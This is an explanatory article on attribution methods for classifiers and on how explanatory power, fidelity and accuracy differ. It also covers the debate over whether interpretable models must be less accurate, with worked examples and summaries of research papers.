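# Explanatory Power and Accuracy in Classifiers, and How Influence Scores Are Checked

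## Classifiers, accuracy, and the scores and heatmaps offered as explanations

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. It might label a photograph "gazelle" or "fire engine", or a patient's record "flu" or "no flu". Most classifiers give each class a number, called the class score, and choose the class with the highest score. Many are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular photograph was classified as a gazelle. Researchers have therefore devised procedures that score each pixel, word or recorded fact by how much it contributed to a decision. Developers often lay these influence scores over the image as a heatmap and offer it as an explanation.

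### Training, testing and accuracy

A classifier learns from training data, which are inputs already labelled with the correct class. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the usual procedure for images. Their network passes a photograph through a series of layers and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes. A loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the label. The training program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with more batches from a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs.

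A model could do well on its training data by memorising them. Developers therefore measure accuracy as the share of correct answers on test data, a separate set of labelled inputs held back from training. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a convolutional network that chose the wrong class for 39.7 percent of held-back photographs, so its accuracy was 60.3 percent. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would reach about 0.1 percent. Accuracy depends only on the final choice, so two classifiers that label the same test inputs correctly have the same accuracy even if they do so for different reasons.

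Class scores can be raw or expressed as probabilities, and it must be clear which an explanation refers to. The last step of many networks, called softmax, exponentiates the raw scores and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities that sum to 1. A class's probability can therefore rise just because the raw scores of other classes fell.

### What an influence score claims

A feature is one component of an input, such as a pixel, a word or a recorded age. An attribution method gives each feature of an input an influence score for the classifier's decision on that input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A high score for headache means that the recorded headache moved this model towards "flu", not that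 headaches are a good sign of flu or have anything to do with its cause.

Infinitely many sets of scores can fit a single prediction, because there is one output and an unknown score for every feature, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Every method therefore has to add assumptions. The most common is a baseline, which is a reference value or input that stands for a feature being absent. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the need for a baseline to how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. An image network needs a number for every pixel, so an absent pixel has to be replaced with some value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list all-zero inputs, population averages, samples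 from the training data and blurred images among the usual substitutes.

Explaining one decision differs from explaining a whole model, and Simonyan and colleagues did both. To explain the model, they searched for an artificial image *I* that maximizes S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is the raw score of a class and the second term keeps the pixel values small. The resulting image shows what raises that score without depending on any particular photograph. To explain a single decision, they ranked the pixels of a given photograph by their effect on the score. The two explanations can disagree because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature that matters to a model in general may be irrelevant to a particular case, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the whole model through a selection of individual decisions, chosen to be representative and not to repeat one another.

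Training examples influence a classifier's output differently from input features. A method that scores features keeps the trained model fixed and varies the input, at least hypothetically. A training example affects the output by shaping the model's parameters during training, so its influence score measures how the output for the same input would differ if the model had learned from different data. The simplest version is the leave-one-out effect, which is the change in output after retraining without that example. A radiologist given a verdict of "pneumonia" might want to know which patches of the scan raised the score, or which earlier patients' scans led the model to respond to such patches. A heatmap of the scan can only help with the first question.

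### The standard attribution methods

Below, S(x) is the score of the class in question for input x, xᵢ is the i-th feature of x, and b is the baseline.

The simplest method is the gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them. To draw a saliency map, the heatmap of influence scores for pixels, they took absolute values and kept the largest of each pixel's three colour channels. The map therefore shows which pixels the score is sensitive to,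 but not whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

Gradient times input multiplies this rate by the feature's value to give xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero, so zero is the baseline whether or not the user chose one. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues point out in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that if black has the value 0, the method never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises it correctly, because every pixel of the ball scores zero.

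Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the single gradient at x with the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to x:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0, at the baseline, to 1, at the actual input. The scores of all features add up to S(x) − S(b), a property called completeness. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. A computer can approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

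Plain gradient maps tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that a person could not tell apart. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the image x to get (1/n) Σ M(x + ε), where M(x) is the map for x and ε is fresh random noise for each copy. They found little visible change beyond 50 copies. The same averaging also works with other gradient-based methods.

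Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the backward pass. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero. An ordinary gradient calculation blocks the backward signal at every ReLU whose input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal at every ReLU where the signal itself is negative. Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is not a true gradient. The method gives sharper pictures, but Wang and colleagues observe that it cannot identify features that count against a class.

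Grad-CAM works at a coarser level. The convolutional layers of an image network produce feature maps, grids that record where in the picture some pattern occurs. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weight each feature map Aₖ of the last such layer by wₖ, the average over all grid positions of the gradient of S with respect to Aₖ. The heatmap is ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ), which keeps only evidence in favour of the class. In the networks they used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, so the heatmap has to be stretched to cover the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the stretched map by a guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

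Other methods run the classifier on altered inputs and need no gradients. One is occlusion, in which Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, that probability fell sharply, and if a ball in the same picture remained visible, the network classified the picture as "tennis ball". For a single feature xᵢ, the score is S(x) − S(x with xᵢ replaced by its baseline value). Each feature or patch requires another run of the network.

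LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, randomly switches many parts of an input on and off, records the classifier's output f(z) for each altered input z, and fits a linear model g to the results. The parts are words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image, which turn grey when off. The fit minimises Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ lists which parts are on and the weight π(z) shrinks with distance from the original input. LIME limits how many parts can have nonzero coefficients and presents those coefficients as the explanation.

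*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which scores features using the Shapley value from game theory. A feature's score is the change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. The scores add up to the difference between the output for a given input and the output expected when no feature is known.

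### One decision, two answers

Suppose a class score depends on two features through f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1). Either feature alone can raise the score to its maximum of 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour to illustrate saturation, where a score has reached its maximum and no longer responds to its inputs. The input to explain is (1, 1), where f = 1, and the baseline is (0, 0), where f = 0.

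At (1, 1), x₁ + x₂ is 2, which is above the ceiling of 1. A slight change in either feature leaves f at 1, so the gradient is 0 for both.

Integrated gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), whose points are (α, α). The features sum to 2α at each point, so f rises at rate 1 with each feature while α is below one half, and the rate is 0 after that. Integrating this rate over α gives 0.5, and multiplying by each feature's change, 1 − 0, gives each a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0).

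| Method | Question about the decision | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does f change if this feature moves slightly from 1? | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | How far does f fall if this feature alone drops to 0? | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the rise from 0 to 1 belongs to this feature if both grow together? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP, with absent features set to 0 | How much does this feature add, averaged over both orders of arrival? | 0.5 | 0.5 |

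These numbers are all calculated correctly, but they are easy to misread. The features are relevant despite their zeros, because removing both would lower the score to 0. The halves do not mean that removing one feature would halve the score, since f(0, 1) is still 1. LIME can give values between 0 and 0.5. If it fits a linear model with a constant term to the four on-and-off combinations and weights them equally, each feature gets 0.5. The coefficients shrink towards 0 as the fit gives less weight to the distant point (0, 0).

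The same divergence appears in a model with no ceiling. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, model the capital that two investments will produce in ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, which shows how much an extra dollar in each would add. But if someone has put $100 into the first and $5 into the second, the first accounts for $105 of the final capital and the second for $50. Ancona and colleagues call scores for tiny changes local and scores measured against a baseline global, although both concern a single decision.

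Changing the baseline also changes what the scores measure, even when the model and its prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey use the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs between the baseline and the input.

### What an explanation adds, and how to check it

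An explanation can reveal a flaw in a classifier that is accurate on data it has never seen. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it labelled 94 percent of held-back messages correctly. But LIME attributed one of its predictions to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The held-back messages came from the same collection and could share its quirks, so the classifier could label them accurately and still fail on messages from elsewhere.

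That argument assumes that LIME's scores were correct, which raises the question of how to check an influence score. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth (an independently known right answer) to compare their maps with, so they looked at whether the highlights fell on the object. But a classifier may really be using the background. If a heatmap marks the leaf beneath a cabbage butterfly, the attribution method may be wrong, or the classifier may in fact rely on leaves. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish faults in the attribution method from faults in the model, or either of these from artefacts of altering the image.

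## What explanatory power means and why accuracy does not measure it

"Explanatory power" can mean how well a classifier explains the world, how well people can follow the classifier itself, or how well a separate account explains the classifier. A medical researcher may want a classifier to show what causes a disease. A doctor may want to follow how it gets from a patient's record to a prediction. An auditor who cannot inspect how the classifier works may settle for a simpler model that makes the same predictions. The same classifier can meet one of these needs well and the others badly.

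| Sense | Question | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanation | Does the model capture the causes behind the data? | Experiments, and tests of whether its relationships hold in new data |
| Understandability | Can a person follow how the model reaches its outputs? | Whether people can work out the output from the input in reasonable time |
| Fidelity | Does a simpler stand-in give the same outputs as the model? | The share of inputs on which the two agree |

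Accuracy compares a model's outputs with the correct labels, which is a different comparison from any of these.

### Models that explain the world

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explanatory statistical modelling, which tests a theory about causes, from predictive modelling, which aims at good predictions for new cases and can use any feature that helps. The price of oil may help to explain air fares on the same day, but a forecast cannot use it because nobody knows it in advance. In the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, information about actors and directors explained some of the viewers' behaviour, but the winning team found that it did not make their best models more accurate.

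Researchers usually report explanatory power as R², the share of the variation in outcomes a model accounts for, calculated on the same data used to fit it. Measuring predictive power requires data held back from fitting. Shmueli warns against inferring predictive power from explanatory power, a common mistake in several sciences. R² measures only association, and the claim that an association is causal has to come from a theory or from the design of the study. A predictive model with no causal theory behind it usually has no causal explanation to assess.

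The two aims can conflict even when the true model is known. For a numerical prediction, the expected squared error on a new case has three parts:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

If many teams each collected their own training data and fit the same kind of model, the error in their predictions would come from noise, bias and variance. Noise is the scatter of outcomes around the true function, which no model can remove. Bias is the gap between the true function and the average of the teams' predictions. Variance is the scatter of their predictions around that average. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, but someone making predictions may accept some bias to get the smallest total error.

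Suppose the true relationship is Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, where the noise has variance 4 and β₂ is 0.3. The two features are uncorrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. With n training examples, each estimated coefficient adds 4/n to the variance of the model's predictions, averaged over the training inputs. Leaving out x₂ removes that variance but adds a squared bias of 0.3², or 0.09.

| Model | Training examples | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Total |
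|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True form, x₁ and x₂ | 25 | 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 4.32 |
| Wrong form, x₁ only | 25 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 4.25 |
| True form, x₁ and x₂ | 100 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 4.08 |
| Wrong form, x₁ only | 100 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 4.13 |

With 25 examples the wrong model predicts better, although it treats a real cause as irrelevant. With 100 examples the true model wins. More generally, leaving out x₂ lowers the error when

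σ² > n · s² · (1 − r²) · β₂²

where σ² is the variance of the noise, s² is the variance of x₂ and r is its correlation with x₁. This is the case of one omitted feature in a general result that Shmueli reports. A false but simpler model therefore has the advantage when the data are noisy, the omitted effect is small, the features are strongly correlated, or the examples are few or cover a narrow range.

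Shmueli treats explanatory and predictive power as two dimensions, so a model can be high or low on each. For example, Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy remained useful to navigators long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) also used planets as a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It predicted each coordinate of a planet's next position by choosing among 7,000 bins, so it was in effect a classifier. On held-back orbits its R² was above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force of gravity on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its outputs. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not contain the distance between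 the two bodies. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

This failure depends on how the network is built. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. A transformer that could look back over a long stretch of the orbit then fitted an ellipse to it, as Kepler had done. When they limited the transformer to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. Either approach can predict an orbit well, so accurate predictions do not show which one a network has learned.

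### Models that a person can follow

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sets out three criteria for an understandable model. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp the whole model and calculate its output. It is decomposable if a person can understand each input, weight and component separately. It is algorithmically transparent if a person can inspect the mathematical steps from input to output.

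Simulatability is the easiest to test on people, although *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard procedure. That study used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. An earlier study asked people to estimate a linear model's output and measured their error. The results depend on the model's size as well as its type. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) points out that a linear model is no longer simulatable when it has very many features, or decomposable when its features are heavily engineered.

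A classifier that labels every skin lesion "benign" meets all three criteria. If 95 percent of lesions are benign, it is also 95 percent accurate. But the label doesn't depend on anything about the lesion, so a person can understand this classifier completely and learn nothing about why any lesion is benign.

A lookup table has one row for every possible input, so 30 yes-or-no features require 2³⁰ rows, or about a billion. Anyone with a search function can find a patient's row and read off the answer, so the table would pass a test of whether people can reproduce its outputs. But simulatability requires that a person be able to take in the whole table, and nobody can. The only available reason for a decision is the entry in that patient's row, and a doctor can learn nothing from it about the next patient.

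Suppose every diseased patient in a collection of scans came from one hospital, which prints a tag in the corner of its images. One classifier responds to the lesion and another to the tag. They give identical outputs on every test scan, so they have the same accuracy and the same value for any other score calculated from those outputs. Both belong to the Rashomon set, the set of all models of a given kind whose error is close to the lowest achievable. The tag classifier may be easier to understand. Telling them apart requires examining how they work or testing them on scans where the two cues disagree, such as a scan with a lesion but no tag.

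Accuracy may still be a rough guide to whether a model uses sensible cues. In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues trained seven image networks to recognise 200 kinds of bird and measured how well their heatmaps matched boxes drawn around the birds. The correlation between accuracy and this match ranged from 0.52 to 0.75, depending on which of four attribution methods produced the heatmaps. But under all four methods, the most accurate network, at 76.5 percent, matched the boxes less well than one at 75.8 percent. Seven networks are also a small sample, and a match with a box measures plausibility, which is how well a heatmap agrees with what people expect, rather than with what the network used.

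### Coverage as a measure of explainability

Mullins (2019), in *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier*, proposes a purely geometric measure. Each input is a point in a space with one axis per feature, and a classifier divides that space into regions, one for each class. An explanation of the decision at a point x is a ball that contains x, though it need not be centred there, and lies entirely within one region, so that every point in the ball gets the same class. The coverage at x is the radius of the largest such ball, or infinity if the balls can grow without limit. A larger ball is a more general explanation. Coverage is low where an overfitted decision tree has created a small region around a few training examples.

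Mullins proves that a classifier with at least two classes has infinite coverage at every point if and only if it is a "refined linear classifier", which has two classes, one on each side of a flat boundary. The definition excludes the boundary because no ball around a boundary point stays on one side.

A flat boundary gives infinite coverage because arbitrarily large balls can contain an input without crossing the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at x₁ = 0 and an input has x₁ = 1. A ball of radius c touches the boundary without crossing it if its centre is on the input's side, at distance c from the boundary, on the perpendicular line through the input. The ball contains the input whenever c is greater than one half, so c has no upper limit. Conversely, Mullins shows that if coverage at a point is infinite, the balls together fill an entire half of the space. Only two such halves fit without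 overlapping, so there can be only two classes, and the boundary between them must be flat. With a curved boundary, some points have only balls of limited size. Inside a circle of radius 1, for example, coverage never exceeds 1.

Coverage works well as a measure for a lookup table whose neighbouring entries differ, because every ball in it is small, but it works less well for the other cases. The classifier that always outputs "benign" also has infinite coverage, and the theorem has to require two classes to exclude it. If the lesion classifier and the tag classifier each apply a threshold to a single feature, both have infinite coverage. Mullins acknowledges that a classifier can be explainable in this sense without having learned correctly from its data.

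The measure also does not account for the number of features, so a linear classifier with 10,000 features scores as well as one with two, although nobody could simulate the larger one. Finite values depend on the features' units. For example, recording age in months instead of years stretches one axis and can change the coverage.

### Accounts that reproduce a model's decisions

If nobody can understand how a model works, a researcher can train a simpler one to imitate it and study that instead. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same output. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that use measures of this kind, the earliest from 1995.

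A stand-in with high fidelity can be more or less accurate than the model. Suppose that in a two-class task, the model labels 90 of 100 inputs correctly and the stand-in agrees with it on 95. With only two classes, exactly one of them is right on each of the five inputs where they disagree. The stand-in therefore labels 85 inputs correctly if the model is right on all five, 95 if the model is wrong on all five, and a number in between otherwise. Equal accuracy does not guarantee high fidelity either, since two models that are each 90 percent accurate agree on only 80 percent of inputs if they never err on the same input.

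In *"Faithful to What?"*, Eshbaugh (2025) found both kinds of divergence in models that predict numbers. A neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear model trained on the same data reached 0.78. A linear stand-in trained to imitate the network matched its outputs with an R² of 0.92 but scored 0.67 on the actual costs. For California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80 percent of incomes and tested them on the top 10 percent. In that top group, the stand-in predicted prices better than the network did, although it matched the network about as closely as it had in the middle range.

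An inaccurate stand-in can be better than an accurate one for showing what a model does. Suppose the tag classifier labels a healthy patient's scan "diseased" because of the tag. A stand-in that gives the same wrong answer and attributes it to the tag explains the mistake, which would be hidden if the stand-in correctly answered "healthy". *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) likewise notes that stand-ins in general may faithfully reproduce a model's errors, and concludes that fidelity and accuracy need separate checks.

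High fidelity can also be trivial. If a model answers "benign" for 95 percent of inputs, a stand-in that always answers "benign" has 95 percent fidelity. One remedy in *Unifying VXAI* is to calculate fidelity for each class, which here gives 100 percent for "benign" and 0 for "malignant". Burger instead compares the stand-in with a constant prediction:

skill = 1 − D(stand-in) / D(constant)

where D is the average squared difference from the model's probabilities. A perfect copy has a skill of 1, and a stand-in no better than the constant has a skill of 0. Burger used this score on stand-ins for a neural network at 50 points near its decision boundary. Over all the altered inputs sampled around each point, the average skill was 0.742. Among those closest to the point it was only 0.258, although that is the region where an explanation of the decision most needs to be right. A fidelity figure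 therefore means little unless it comes with the inputs on which it was measured.

One model can match another's outputs perfectly and still give a wrong account of the reasons for them. The lesion classifier reproduces the tag classifier's outputs on the test scans with 100 percent fidelity, but an auditor who used it as a stand-in would wrongly conclude that the tag classifier responds to lesions. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem by asking eleven language models yes-or-no questions about a text. They recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change. For the typical pair of models, r² was 0.718 between their answers but only 0.451 between the effects of removing sentences.

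Part of this gap arises because models that are usually right also agree with one another. When Chlenski and colleagues compared only questions with the same correct answer, the gap narrowed, and it reversed for questions that both models answered correctly. Still, an r² of 0.451 means that one model's sentence effects account for less than half of the variation in the other's. Faithfulness tests, such as deleting the features that an explanation highlights, check for this kind of mismatch directly.

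### Three results from the same stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) obtained evidence on all three senses from one set of models. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict either death or a combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. All eight performed almost equally well. Given a later patient who had the outcome and one who did not, each model assigned the higher risk to the patient who had it about 79 percent of the time.

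The language model GPT-6 Astra then queried these models and altered copies of them, and wrote a formula to approximate each one. The formulas matched the models closely, with an average R² of 0.976, but they were hard to follow because they had a median of 128 terms. A simpler approximation with 42 terms, of the kind an analyst might fit, reached an R² of 0.959.

GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 relationships in the eight original models that were not established risk factors. Only 11 percent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of features. All 17 established relationships in the comparison held. The test required a statistically clear effect, so some relationships that failed may be real but weak. Those that passed are still only associations. Apart from what doctors already knew, then, an accurate description of what a model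 has learned can be mostly a description of noise.

### Choosing a classifier by its explanations

In an early experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people when accuracy is misleading. They took the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and trained a second version after removing many of the words that would not generalise. To test both versions on text from outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

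| Classifier | Accuracy on held-back newsgroup messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each person saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, for up to six documents with up to six words highlighted in each, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

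The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The documents were either random or selected to be representative, with 100 people in each of the four combinations. People were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four, and did best with LIME and representative documents. Since the simpler method also worked, their success is weak evidence that LIME's scores were correct. The explanations only had to show people words that plainly had nothing to do with religion, whereas a suspicious patch in a medical scan may be much harder to recognise.

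In a second experiment, people improved the original classifier. Ten participants read its explanations and marked words for removal, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained a separate classifier without the words each person marked. Five new people then did the same for each of those ten classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting fifty. Average accuracy on the web pages rose over the three rounds, although none of the participants saw those pages. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, and when the explanations were for representative documents, participants removed about 200 words over the three rounds.

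## Whether an understandable model must be less accurate

Removing words such as "Posting" improved the reasons behind the newsgroup classifier's decisions but lowered its accuracy on held-back messages. Many researchers expect to lose accuracy whenever they restrict a classifier to forms that people can follow. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this conflict between accuracy and interpretability the "Occam dilemma". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, plotted the trade-off as a curve but warned that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) still describes a frequent choice between interpretable models with limited performance and black boxes, whose workings people cannot follow.

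### The case for a trade-off

Let F be the set of all models a developer could train, and E the part of F that people can follow. The argument needs four premises:

1. Restricting the choice to E removes candidates, so the lowest error in E cannot be below the lowest error in F.
2. E is small, because people can follow only models with few parts, such as a decision tree with a handful of leaves.
3. The best model in F lies outside E and beats everything in E by a margin that matters.
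4. The developer can find that model, or one nearly as good, from the available training data.

Mathematically, removing candidate models cannot raise the accuracy of the best one available, but it may leave that accuracy unchanged. When data are scarce, the developer often can't find the better model. In the earlier example with 25 training examples, the simpler model predicted better even though its form was wrong. Most of the dispute is about whether the difference in accuracy is large.

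Breiman thought that an understandable model must be less accurate. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction, and observed that linear regression was usually less accurate than neural networks. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that he judged simple models by poor examples. His trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses each split by a rule of thumb without searching for the best tree overall. Current programs can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes. Linear models are also too rigid for many purposes. For example, the risk that an offender will reoffend falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot represent. A generalised additive model can represent this pattern because it adds up a separate curve for each feature, and a person can still read each curve on its own.

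### Many good models, some of them simple

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a general reason to expect a small margin on many datasets. Their argument concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

Here L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the allowed margin. With θ = 0.01, the set contains every model whose error is within one percentage point of the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F in the set.

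Models can be represented as points, with models that behave alike close together. If every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within a distance δ of it, then any ball of radius δ that fits inside the set contains a simple model, because there is one within δ of the ball's centre. If ten such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least ten simple models. The error also has to change gradually between neighbouring models, since otherwise a good model could have only bad neighbours and no ball would fit.

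Semenova and colleagues give a deliberately artificial example in which the simple models are a random sample of all the models. If 1 percent of 100,000 models are good, a sample of 526 has only about a 0.5 percent chance of containing no good models. If 0.1 percent are good, the sample must include 5,156 models to keep that chance as low.

Noise matters because it makes models harder to tell apart. Suppose a two-class model has error e on correct labels, and chance flips each label with probability ρ. Its expected error on the flipped labels is

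e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

With ρ = 0.2, a 5-point gap between two models shrinks to 3 points, so more models fall within any fixed margin of the best.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe another route to simpler models, through the developer's choices. Label noise raises the variance of the error. If a model is wrong on 10 percent of examples with correct labels, flipping 20 percent of the labels raises the variance per example from 0.09 to 0.19. Training performance then predicts performance on new data less well. The developer notices this in validation and switches to a simpler kind of model, where a larger share of the candidates are close to the best, so an even simpler model is more likely to be good enough. In the paper's experiments, adding label noise to real datasets did lead validation to select shallower decision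 trees. The paper also cites estimates that between 8.0 and 38.5 percent of labels in real datasets are wrong.

Much of the conclusion depends on the developer's switch to a simpler kind of model. If validation favours that kind, the simpler models are already at least as accurate, and the larger Rashomon ratio only adds the prospect of simplifying further. The simpler model may also still be too complex to understand. For example, a developer who moves from a tree with 1,000 leaves to one with 200 still has a tree too large for anyone to follow.

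### Where the argument fails

Rudin states two conditions for the trade-off to disappear. The data must be noisy enough to produce many good models, and simple functions must be able to approximate complex ones well. She says image recognition and language fail the first condition because they involve little noise. Whether a photograph contains a chair, for example, is not random. Very large neural networks dominate such problems.

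Butbaia, Lee and Ruehle (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Kronecker Coefficients*, trained models to predict whether a Kronecker coefficient is zero. These coefficients are whole numbers that arise in the algebra of permutations, and the data contain no noise. The interpretable models reached about 83 percent accuracy and yielded explicit formulas, while the transformers exceeded 99 percent accuracy.

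The second condition can fail even when the data are noisy. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A model that adds a score for each feature and applies a threshold can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, for 75 percent accuracy. If 20 percent of the labels are then flipped at random, the true rule scores 80 percent and the best additive model scores 65 percent, a gap of 15 points, compared with 25 without the noise.

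A tree with four leaves represents this rule exactly. But if there are ten features and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are present, the tree needs 1,024 leaves. A person can still state that rule in one sentence, so the obstacle here is the form of the model, not the limits of human understanding.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify, so they suggest a practical sign to look for. If several very different learning methods perform about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and searching for an understandable model is worth the effort.

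### Evidence from tables

That sign appears in a dataset that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining black boxes. The task is to predict from 23 features whether a borrower will default. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared seven types of model and found accuracies between 69.7 and 73.8 percent. An interpretable additive model scored highest, and an eight-layer neural network scored 72.2 percent. The reported uncertainties are around 2 points, so the order means little, but the black boxes had no visible advantage. A decision tree with only seven leaves also reached about 72 percent.

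This is one dataset, and no method does well on it. Broader comparisons support the same conclusion, with some qualifications. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a newer generation of additive models, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes the results as strong evidence against a trade-off. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts an older finding by Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets, though the last 10 percent may matter in some applications.

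*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested seven interpretable classification methods on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking among them. This suggests that a poor result from one interpretable method is weak evidence that the others will also do poorly. The study did not include black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, a developer loses by avoiding them. Methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train.

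### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin prefers interpretable models partly because they can help people improve accuracy. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that included dispatchers' typed notes and cable data going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. But the power company's engineers could read the logistic regression models, and their comments helped her team find faults in the data and restate the problem, which raised accuracy overall. A comparison on a fixed dataset would miss this benefit. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors conclude that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models where possible, rather than black boxes explained afterwards.

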